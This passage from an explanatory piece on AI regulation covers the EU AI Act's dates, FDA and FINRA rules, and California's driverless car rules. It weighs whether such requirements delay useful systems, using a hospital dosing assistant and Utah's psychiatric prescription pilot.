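As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Providers should check the EU's Official Journal for the dates in force, because guides written before the amendments may give only the original dates.

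In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. Significant changes to a device may need a new FDA review. Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application.

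The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled device describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers the rest of a device's life, including monitoring after sale. FDA guidance sets out what the agency expects but does not bind manufacturers, who may meet the law in another way.

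Some software for clinicians falls outside the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A dosage assistant that shows the nurse its source is more likely to meet this condition than one that gives only a number, but the hospital would need legal advice on the other conditions. Utah's agreements don't change federal law, and the state's AI office says its pilots don't change the FDA's jurisdiction.

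The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, states that existing rules apply when firms use generative AI, but creates no new duties. A firm therefore can't avoid its obligations by blaming the software if its chatbot misstates a fund's fees.

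California's rules for self-driving cars are more specific. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a power to close an area during a public safety incident. Driverless cars inside must leave, and no others may enter. The regulations also broaden data reporting, which should make it easier to measure failures relative to how much the cars are driven.

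### Do such requirements delay useful systems?

Delaying deployment can also harm people. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and automated renewals could free clinicians for harder cases. Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that innovators should be able to proceed "without waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out". If Waymo's 82% figure is roughly right, keeping its cars off all roads until they were flawless would lead to more injuries.

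The argument for launching immediately is strongest when there is already good evidence that a system is better than current practice. Suppose pharmacists and nurses now make 3 severe dosing errors per 10,000 questions, and the assistant would make 1. At 6,000 questions a month, each month of delay allows 1.2 severe errors that the assistant would have prevented. But if the assistant would make 10 errors per 10,000, each month of use adds 4.2. On these figures, launching now does less expected harm only if the hospital is more than 78% sure that the assistant has the lower error rate. A month of silent running could make the hospital much surer, but would allow about one preventable severe error if the assistant turns out to be good.

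Staging also lets an organisation start with low-risk uses while it gathers evidence about the rest. Utah, for example, can permit acne creams without permitting every drug. But staging doesn't settle how much evidence an organisation needs before the first patient. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

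According to Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. That is reassuring, but answering the board also requires the number of renewals and an estimate of how many incidents went unreported. An analysis in JAMA Health Forum, cited in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, found meaningful safeguards in the pilot but limited pre-deployment evidence. Silent running would have supplied some of that evidence without exposing patients to the AI's decisions.

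Some requirements cause delay without making anyone safer. A small clinic gains little from writing a long risk document that nobody checks against results, and the burden may stop it from using a good system at all. A requirement is easier to justify when it produces a measurement that could change the deployment decision, and when its burden rises with the harm an error could do. California's freeway restriction largely meets that standard, because it targets the roads where the failure recurred and still lets Waymo give more than half a million rides a week elsewhere.
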